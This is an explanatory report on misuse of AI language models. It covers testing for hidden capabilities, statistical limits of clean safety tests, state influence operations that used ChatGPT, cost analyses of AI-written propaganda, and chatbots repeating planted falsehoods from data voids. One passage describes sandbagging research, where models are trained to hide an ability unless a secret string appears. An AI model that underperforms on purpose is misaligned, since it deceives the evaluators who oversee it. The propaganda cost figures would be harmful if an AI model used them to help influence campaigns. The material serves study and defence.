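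These figures may overstate what an ordinary user would get. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of the model's submissions was right, and in half of the main runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. Someone asking a medical question has no such feedback. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests. But a hacker can usually see whether a break-in worked and can keep trying until it does, so counting any correct submission seems fair for hacking.

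Academic studies tend to err in the other direction. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers since 2022 that had tested language models. The typical paper used a model well behind the best one available at the time, by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in February and November 2025. The lag was only about a third as large in the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with a known score, so some of the measured lag may come from guessing the dates of the others. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models said whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies and cannot say how many conclusions would change. They cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the elicitation method mattered much more than the model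 version on certain agent tasks.

Testing is harder still if a model scores badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To study it, they train models to hide an ability, for example by answering correctly only if the prompt contains a secret string. They then check whether a tester without the string can recover the ability. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, is one of the strongest methods for recovering it, and often needs only a small number of correct answers. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses fine-tuning as a baseline for a newer technique that alters selected components inside the model.

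Finding a missing ability is somewhat easier in these experiments than in practice. The experimenters know which ability is missing, because they hid it, and they have the correct answers to train on, whereas a developer looking for an unknown ability has neither of these advantages.

### Inputs that nobody had tried

Users can sometimes put a model to an unintended use just by making a new request in an ordinary way. *AI Dungeon* was a text adventure game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Ganguli and colleagues recount how players found inputs that made it discuss any topic, which gave them general access to GPT-3 through the game. No new ability had to emerge, and OpenAI knew that GPT-3 could write about other things, but people were surprised by how much of the model players could reach through a fantasy game.

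Ganguli and colleagues also asked language models to predict recidivism, or whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. As far as they knew, nobody had used language models for this before. They don't think anyone ever should, and chose the task partly for that reason.

The data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Journalists at ProPublica had used it to show that COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was inaccurate and racially biased. For each defendant, the researchers wrote a short description giving age, sex, the current charge and previous convictions. They then asked the model whether this person would offend again, using the same wording as an earlier study of human volunteers. They first gave the model 50 other defendants as examples, with their actual outcomes. The researchers compared the probabilities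 the model gave to "Yes" and "No", and ran the experiment twice, with and without the defendant's race.

Accuracy rose with size, reaching 63% for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Including race in the description made no significant difference to accuracy, but it widened the racial gap in errors. Among people who had not reoffended, the largest model wrongly predicted that they would 1.5 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones when the description left out race, and 2.21 times as often when it included race. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, although the language model made this kind of error less often than COMPAS for both groups.

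This is decent evidence that a general model can perform a harmful task that nobody designed it for, but weaker evidence about bias in any real court. Ganguli and colleagues warn that the data contain measurement errors and that other definitions of fairness can lead to different results. For instance, when they compared overall accuracy for Black and white defendants, they saw no clear trend with model size. The model may also have learned part of the task, and some of the bias, from the 50 solved examples.

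The recidivism result isn't really an example of a sudden jump, although the paper presents it alongside several. Accuracy climbed towards that of COMPAS, and the racial gap grew smoothly once the models passed about 12 billion parameters. Anyone with access to the smaller models could have predicted the result, but only by first testing them on questions about criminal defendants.

### How developers search for hidden abilities

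A developer usually starts with a list of harms it fears, such as help with chemical weapons, and builds tests for each. It hires people to attack the model, which the industry calls red-teaming, and uses other models to write far more attacking prompts than people could. To see what a determined user might achieve, it can fine-tune the model, give it tools and let it make many attempts. Some developers then release the model to a small group and watch what happens.

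Most of this depends on the original list of misuse scenarios. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, especially for systems whose abilities depend on the prompt, tools and surrounding software. They add that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

One way to avoid the list would be to examine the model's internal workings to see what it has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to do this, and have identified many features and some of the mechanisms that connect them, even in large models. But in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the crucial failures that ordinary testing misses.

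Shah and colleagues consider public deployment one of the best ways to identify new abilities, since users will try things that no tester would. They are probably right, but some of those users are criminals, who have no reason to report what they find.

### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 trials and the model never does the harmful thing. A failure rate as high as about 0.3% would still be reasonably compatible with that result. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because −ln 0.05 is very nearly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

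For 1,000 clean trials the limit is 0.3%. The true rate may well be lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures over 10 million uses. To show with the same confidence that 10 million uses would produce no more than one failure on average, the developer would need 30 million clean trials. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

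All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose one user in 100,000 makes a certain kind of request, the model always answers it harmfully, and no tester has thought of it. The developer will find no failures however many trials it runs, but 10 million users will still produce about 100. Attackers increase that number because they look for inputs that produce harmful answers and share them.

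Developers' published results can be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one early report of a zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, so it shows little about performance on other tasks. Anthropic counted tasks, giving the model 30 attempts at each. Google gave the model between 5 and 30 attempts at each task, depending on its difficulty, and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Readers can't simply use any of these numbers as n in the rule of three. If a report gives 0% without the number of trials or how it rounded, readers can't tell whether there were no failures. This sample of reports was too small and selective to show how common such reporting is.

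Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from a test that finds no harmful behaviour. A model that refuses a request once may comply if someone asks again, so they estimate the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour instead of recording a single answer. Even if each query has only a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of 10,000 queries succeeds is about 63%.

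Much of the risk tends to come from a few unusually effective queries, and a larger set of queries will contain more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues take the ten most effective queries in the test and transform each query's probability p into −log(−log p). The highest expected value on this scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten transformed values and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

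They tested this method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using queries written by another model. From 900 queries, they forecast the risk for 90,000 queries, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is useful when a test that finds no harmful responses might be wrong by much more. Across all their settings, the method made the dangerous error of underestimating the risk of the worst query about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

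The forecasts have limits that matter for real attacks. To save computing, most of the experiments measured how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is only a stand-in for useful instructions. The test and forecast queries came from the same source, and the simulated attackers, unlike real ones, did not learn from their failures. The method also cannot be used to find behaviours that researchers have not thought of, because they have to choose a behaviour before they can estimate its probability.

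## Covert influence operations run with chatbots

Propagandists who use chatbots rely on an ability that every developer knows about. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it listed misleading articles and faked social media posts among the uses it feared. The company now has a fair amount of evidence about how propagandists use chatbots. It had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

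Before an influence operation can affect anyone, the people behind it have to plan it, write the material, invent someone to publish the material and get it in front of readers. A model can help at each stage, but much more at some than at others.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. OpenAI called the Russian group Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines.

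The Dark Clark operation worked in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators apparently controlled a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. The centre recruited local people who seem to have had no idea they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees did their research in good faith, and that much of what the centre published was their own work rather than AI text.

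The operators mainly asked ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also had it produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. In most cases, though, OpenAI did not see them using its models to make campaign material.

One report described a hoax from May 2026. The operators said they had e-mailed schools from a fake address, posing as the education authority in Lima, Peru, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Polish news report about the event then led a far-right member of the European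 Parliament to suggest barring people who professed support for Bandera from entry.

The Bogus Bylines operation used seven invented journalists to offer editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles in English, draft the pitches and write internal reports. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. It thought the operation looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for a client, but could not identify the firm.

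### Planning and paperwork

The Russian operators' heavy use of ChatGPT for office work is not unusual. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), a review of how AI is changing influence operations, describes Iranian state propagandists using Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. Models save such people time much as they do other office workers, and none of this office work reaches the public.

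Paperwork can expose an operation, however. Dark Clark's reports gave OpenAI a written account of the campaign to compare with press coverage. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators' use of AI as a shortcut helped get them caught. The reports were also unreliable, since the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The Peruvian hoax is better supported than most of their claims because newspapers covered the result, but the e-mail is known from the operators' own account.

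### What a model saves on writing

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) estimated how much money a language model saves a propagandist who needs many short posts. Russian troll farms are offices that employ people to post under false names. Press reports and job advertisements suggest that these workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, at an average cost of about $0.44 a post.

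With a model, the worker reviews drafts and throws away the bad ones, so

cost per usable post = (generation cost + review cost per draft) / share of drafts usable.

The division is needed because the propagandist also pays for discarded drafts. Suppose that generating a draft costs $0.01 and that the worker can review drafts five times as fast as writing posts. Review then costs $0.088 per draft, for a total of $0.098.

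| Share of drafts usable | Cost per usable post | Compared with $0.44 for a human writer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.98 | more than twice as much |
| 25% | $0.39 | 11% less |
| 50% | $0.20 | 55% less |
| 75% | $0.13 | 70% less |
| 100% | $0.10 | 78% less |

Using the model breaks even when about 22% of its drafts are usable. Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 combinations of wages, output and review speeds, and got an average break-even point of 25%, with a 95% range from 12% to 51%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the review speed, because the only figures for it came from studies of programmers using AI to complete code. The price of running the model matters little because wages make up most of the cost. Current models surely produce usable drafts far more than a quarter of the time, so the case for using one is strong on cost alone.

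The savings from using a language model are modest for a government. Musser estimated that a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million on average if 75% of the drafts were usable. Few campaigns are that big. Bogus Bylines placed fewer than seven articles a month, which one competent writer could have produced by hand.

The Iranian operators probably lacked a competent writer of English. Linvill told NPR that AI gave them language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. The cost formula does not account for this improvement in quality.

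Better writing also removes clues that investigators rely on. Troll farms have often pasted the same message into many accounts, which makes the accounts easy to link. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that they repeat messages because people tend to find a claim truer after seeing it several times. A model can word the claim in a thousand ways, so a search for identical posts no longer finds the network.

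In December 2023, journalists at the BBC and researchers at Clemson exposed the propaganda site DCWeekly as part of a Russian-backed network. *Generative propaganda*, by a team led by Morgan Wack, compares the site's articles from before and after its operators adopted AI. The site's output doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, and it covered a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The study compares one site with its own past, so other changes at the site may explain some of the growth.

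### Fake people and fake institutions

Fake accounts used to be easier to spot. In the McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, DiResta recalls that many misused slang, copied their material or posted spam. A model can write in the style of a particular community, and if it runs as an agent, it can also converse with people who reply to the fake account.

Recent operators have done much of the work of inventing an institution without AI. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the institute's website, which listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles attributed to the experts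 and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online. One article called Germany's former "traffic light" governing coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light, which suggests ordinary machine translation.

The operators used ChatGPT for social media posts that linked to the site, and told it to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. OpenAI began by investigating those posts, which led it to the rest of the operation.

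### Getting anyone to read it

Cheaper text does little for an operation that cannot find readers. Suppose an operation publishes 100,000 posts and spends $200,000 on fake accounts and paid influencers. Writing the posts by hand costs $44,000. Using a model that produces usable drafts 75% of the time reduces that to about $13,000. The total falls by 13%, from $244,000 to $213,000, but the audience is no larger. The operators could spend the savings on more than 200,000 extra posts, but hardly anyone will see them if the accounts have no followers.

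The $200,000 figure is invented, but Musser notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than writing the content. At its height, the Russian operation around the 2016 US election had a team of 400 people publishing almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three items per person a week, so writing cannot have taken much of their time unless the count leaves out most of their comments.

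Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations into influence operations, likewise identified distribution as their main obstacle in Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024). OpenAI said at the time that none of the operations it had stopped had gained a significantly larger audience through its services.

The two operations from October 2026 fit this pattern. OpenAI rates reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far material spreads beyond the operators' own accounts. The Iranian comments, which cost almost nothing to generate, drew few likes or replies and got a 2. The Iranian articles got a 4 because real outlets published them. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many people read the articles. Dark Clark got a 5, the highest rating OpenAI had given, because a politician had responded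 publicly to the school hoax. The most far-reaching episode depended on an e-mail that a Spanish speaker could have written in ten minutes, so the model probably added little risk.

Not everyone agrees that distribution will remain the obstacle. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that propagandists could now deliver material as well as develop it with unprecedented speed and scale. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) offers some support for this view. It describes a group, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write both its posts and the code to automate logging in and posting. Automation makes a network of accounts less work to run, but the operators still have to find followers or persuade an editor.

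### Attention and belief

Experiments suggest that AI-written propaganda can change what readers say they believe. In a study of GPT-3, researchers had the model write articles making the same claims as real propaganda and measured the effect on readers' opinions. They later published on the subject in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*. As Musser summarises the results, GPT-3's articles could shift opinions on sensitive political issues, and with light editing they did so even better than the originals. But the participants read what the researchers gave them, while a real propagandist first has to get people to open the article. (Experiments in which a chatbot argues with someone face a similar difficulty.)

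A Clemson study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* measures attention to Storm-1516, a Russian network active since 2023, rather than belief in its stories. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that the network has links to Russian military intelligence and that US Vice-President JD Vance repeated one of its stories. According to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, the network usually supports an invented claim with forged documents and AI-generated personas, publishes it on a fake news site and spreads it on X.

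Linvill and his co-author Patrick Warren explained the study in an interview, Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026). They followed 11 false stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife, including a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the Cartier story appeared, and people could hardly discuss it without using the word "Cartier". So the researchers could compare the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained the keyword before and after the story came out.

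In the week after a Russian story about the yacht, the car or the jewellery appeared, posts about that story made up on average about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy. The share beforehand was close to zero, so the story is a convincing explanation for the increase.

The 8% figure covers everyone who discussed a story, presumably including people who mocked or debunked it. It may also be high for the network's output as a whole, because the 11 stories were unusually well documented and stories that nobody noticed are less likely to end up in such a sample. The researchers did not try to isolate AI's contribution. Linvill argues that attention is valuable to Russia even if nobody changes their mind, because politicians may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe. That is plausible, and the Polish politician's reaction to the school event looks like a small example, but the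 8% figure does not measure this effect.

DiResta similarly concludes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether the campaigns affect public opinion.

### Around the 2026 midterms

Foreign operators published material about American politics before the congressional elections of November 2026. In June, OpenAI reported on two groups of accounts, probably from China, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). One group generated posts opposing data centre construction in the United States. Bogus Bylines was still placing articles in October, mostly about the war with Iran and less often about American politics. Storm-1516, which others have accused of interfering in earlier US elections, was also still active. In the interview with Jackson and Hendrix, published a month after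 the vote, Linvill said it had put out new stories the week before.

This is evidence of attempted influence, but it doesn't show whether the attempts changed how anyone voted. Axios reported in 2025 that the US government was cutting back its work on exposing influence campaigns, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence than it once was that no operation took place.

### Refusals, bans and takedowns

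Training a model to refuse requests for propaganda works poorly against covert influence operations because most of their requests look innocent. A real journalist might also ask for help polishing an article about Iran, and many office workers write reports to a superior. A request to forge a leaked document is easier to recognise, but an operator can avoid mentioning that the document is a forgery.

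Account bans rely on more information, since investigators can look at everything a user has asked for over several months. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) recommends focusing on patterns of behaviour instead of single exchanges. But a banned operator can come back. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, and the Russian operators got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned a year after the company first exposed it. The operation was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

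Musser assumed that a worker needs between half an hour and two hours to replace a banned account, at an average cost of $6.84. If 75% of drafts are usable and the other figures are those in the table, a developer would have to ban the propagandist about once every 30 drafts to make writing by hand cheaper.

That calculation changes if the propagandist can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer cannot see the requests and has no account to close. The developer can train the model to refuse, but the user can train it further until it complies. Suppose the best open-weight model produces usable drafts 70% of the time, compared with 75% for the closed one. The propagandist should switch once bans come more often than about once in 1,000 drafts. Bans at that rate add roughly one cent to the cost of a post, and stricter monitoring cannot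 add more because the propagandist would switch.

Many propagandists still use ChatGPT. Musser suggests that they may prefer a convenient tool to the cheapest one, and notes that in 2023 networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because nobody had checked the output. This carelessness helps OpenAI find them. OpenAI's 30 cases are a skewed sample, however, because an operation run entirely on an open-weight model would not appear in the company's records.

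Threat reports make a ban more useful because they let newspapers and social media companies look for the same names and websites. After the October report, Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists, took down their author pages. Platforms can also remove the accounts that spread the material, as X did with a network of 200,000. These removals work against the operation whichever model wrote the text. But Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University warns in a McCourt School interview that propagandists who lose their accounts on one platform generally move to another that is less willing or able to track them.

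Labelling is less promising. A developer can watermark text with a statistical pattern of word choices that software can detect, but at the time of Musser's analysis, a user with the model's weights could remove the known kinds of watermark by further training. A label for AI-assisted articles would also apply to many honest ones. In Dark Clark's case, readers needed to know who was paying for the research, and the label would have missed the research that unsuspecting employees wrote themselves.

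### Whether the defence belongs outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that defences against misuse must mostly be located outside the model, because the model lacks the information needed to tell good uses from bad ones. An e-mail that asks someone to open an attachment is harmful only if the attachment is, and the model has no access to the attachment. A propagandist could use even a model that refused every request for a false statement, by having it summarise true news stories and then adding the misleading context themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did.

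They therefore want defenders to focus on where attackers use the output, for example by detecting fake accounts on social media. But they accept that developers should still make models refuse to produce material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, and they count the ability to monitor users as a possible safety advantage of closed models.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that intervening at the level of the model sometimes makes sense, as does intervening elsewhere, and that ruling out either altogether is unhelpful. Given the exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor allow, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. The October cases mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor on refusals, since no refusal policy could have separated the Iranian operators' requests from a real journalist's. But a developer exposed both operations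 by looking through its own users' accounts, and the editors who published the articles had not noticed anything.

Downstream defence also burdens people who did not build the model. Editors have to check that their contributors exist, and schools have to check that official-looking e-mails are genuine. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this and think developers have a moral obligation to bear some of the burden, though they know of no legal way to make them do so.

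The journalist Derek Thompson objects on different grounds. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because some of its risks are unknown even to its developers, and that this can justify stopping companies from releasing a product. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions gain little time, and that governments should use that time to make society more resilient. A few months may matter a good deal if a new model turns out to have a dangerous ability that nobody has prepared for, but they would have made very little difference against Bogus Bylines, whose operators needed only fluent English and editors who did not check whether the writers were real.

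## Chatbots that repeat planted falsehoods

A propagandist whose story editors won't publish may still reach readers through a chatbot that searches the web. The user means no harm, and the propagandist doesn't need an account with the chatbot's developer.

### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online in which a man claiming to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, accused him of misconduct. The accusation was false and the video was probably AI-generated. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, describes the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. More than 850,000 people saw the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers, including the social network analysis company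 Graphika, traced the video to Storm-1516, the Russian network behind the stories about Zelenskyy's yacht and car.

Almost 24 hours after the video came out, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. The pages it cited did not mention the matter. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine of the factual claims in AI Overviews.

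The question was harder than it looks because someone had accused Talarico, but in a fake video. A good answer would have said that the only accusation came from an unverified video. Rebuttals were just starting to appear. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real man whose name the video used said it was not him, but it was dated 21 October, too late for a voter who had asked the evening before.

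In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterm elections, and Microsoft had acknowledged that election information changes quickly and can be incomplete. Neither company answered NewsGuard's request for comment.

### How a false claim gets into an answer

A chatbot with web access turns the user's question into search queries, copies text from the pages it finds into the model's input, and has the model write an answer from that text. This process is vulnerable to data voids, which are topics on which few or no reliable pages exist. Inventing an event creates a data void, because newspapers rarely report that something has not happened.

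For example, Russian state media announced in July 2026 that Russian troops had "liberated" the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. Russia had not captured the town, so mainstream outlets had no reason to write about it. Search engines rank pages against one another, so a poor page can come first if it has no competition. A search for news of the capture would mostly find the state media announcements. When researchers asked Mistral Large, a French model, whether Russia had taken the town, one of its answers was a plain yes. Someone reading a list of links would at least have seen that they led to Russian state agencies.

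Propagandists can also make one source look like several. The British think tank Demos studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under sanctions. According to *AI Manipulation*, by Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, chatbots cited the operation's material through 437 different links, on sites that reinforced one another. More than 50 companies sell legitimate versions of these techniques to businesses that want to appear in AI answers. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) describes an alleged fraud. The FBI says that a man in Oregon used planted pages to make Google's summaries present him as an American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

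It is less clear that Russian propagandists are targeting chatbots. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from chatbots without targeting them, and *Haversack of RAG*, flyingpenguin's hostile review of the Demos report, objects that the report did not show intent.

### Search results and training data

A propagandist could also try to plant falsehoods in the text that developers use for training, a practice known as "LLM grooming". This is slower than planting them in search results, which can work within hours, because enough pages to affect what the model learns have to be online when a developer collects its data. But the effect would then be in the model's weights, so it would appear even with web search switched off and would outlast the pages. A falsehood planted in search results stops working when the page disappears or better pages outrank it. The claim about Talarico was a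 day old, so the chatbots almost certainly got it through web search.

Most of the worry about grooming concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites based in Moscow. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in a year, and that NewsGuard found ten chatbots repeating its arguments a third of the time. John Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, has claimed that his sites "infected" about 35% of the world's AI (University of Technology Sydney, 2025). That number deserves little trust, since propagandists have an incentive to exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

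In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested the two explanations against each other. In April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. They reasoned that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites should have appeared in answers to all sorts of questions, but all 34 answers that cited them came from very specific questions that closely matched the network's stories, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia.

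This is good evidence that data voids explain the citations, but weaker evidence about training data, because citations normally come from web searches. A better test of grooming would compare models trained before and after the pages appeared, with search turned off.

Governments can probably influence training data without covertly planting anything. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attributed this to state control of Chinese-language media, and found the same pattern in other countries with little press freedom.

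### The test on Claude and Mistral

A test commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that tracks disinformation sites, produced much higher figures. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), published in October, covers Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The researchers looked for topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered, and wrote questions about them. Each model gave 128 answers to questions on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

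"Repeated" includes answers that warned the reader. Claude's answer about Volnoye attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media, with no independent confirmation. That is close to what a careful journalist would write, and it still counts towards the 70%. GDI also reports how often the repeated claims came with a warning, so it is possible to work out the shares of all 128 answers:

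| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it, with a specific warning or a contradiction | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

The two models therefore differ greatly on the measure that matters most to a reader. Mistral was also inconsistent. The researchers asked it about Volnoye eight times, and its answers ranged from reporting no evidence of a capture to stating the capture as fact.

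If GDI repeated every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions, and a few unusual topics could shift the result a lot. A more important limit is that GDI picked the questions on which chatbots were most likely to fail, so the 70% measures how chatbots behave inside a data void, not how often users end up in one.

### Why other audits reach different figures

The largest audit so far found that chatbots seldom repeat Kremlin narratives. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe a system that generated 6,000 questions from Russian propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 responses. Fewer than 10% of responses to questions about a Kremlin narrative agreed with it, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions. More than half of the responses that gave the Kremlin's view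 of events also cast doubt on it.

Greene and Shapiro say earlier studies overstated the problem mainly because they were too small, but that can't be the whole explanation. A small sample makes a figure less certain without raising it on average, and Alyukov and colleagues got 5% from 13 questions. The choice of questions probably matters more. If one question in twenty about Ukraine fell into a data void, and chatbots repeated the false claim in 70% of those cases and 2% of the others, the overall rate would be 5.4%. GDI and Greene and Shapiro could therefore both be right.

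NPR's test with NewsGuard in July 2026 shows the effect of good coverage. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. The testers asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six corrected the premise. Reporters had presumably covered the attack on the monastery, a World Heritage Site, whereas nobody had covered the capture of Volnoye. The testers asked one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, and the chatbots debunked the claim about three-quarters of the time.

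Some of the remaining differences come from what counts as a failure. Demos collected 3,000 responses from five models. Miller reports that 16.6% of them served the aim of the Foundation to Battle Injustice and another 30.9% used its claims without flagging the source. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) adds that only 52% refuted the claims outright. The failure rate in the same data is therefore about one in six or nearly one in two, depending on whether unflagged use counts as a failure. The highest figure, a 90% failure rate for answers about elections, comes from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That study counted bias and poor choice of sources as failures, along with factual errors, which appeared in only about 36% of the election answers.

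NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, the comparison that comes closest to measuring marginal risk. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. By that standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claims most of the time. Google objected that such queries are rare. That is a fair reason not to treat the figures as everyday error rates, but it doesn't explain why the summaries did worse than the links on the same questions.

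### What could stop it

Account bans worked against Bogus Bylines because its operators had accounts. In this case only the voter has an account, and banning her would not help. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help either, because asking whether a candidate faces an accusation is a legitimate use of a chatbot.

Chatbots can also decline to answer when the evidence is thin. In 2024, most declined many questions about news and politics. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that a year later they mostly answered, and that the share of responses with false information in NewsGuard's tests rose from 18% to 35%. The earlier refusals also kept users from a lot of accurate news, so developers are unlikely to bring them all back, but they can restore some. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that had failed, Bing stopped generating summaries for them,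 though this kind of fix comes only after the harm is done.

Better source ranking would help when a reliable page exists but ranks too low, though not in a true data void, where there is nothing better to promote. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill gaps in advance. This might be feasible for a long-running story about laboratories, but not for a video released yesterday.

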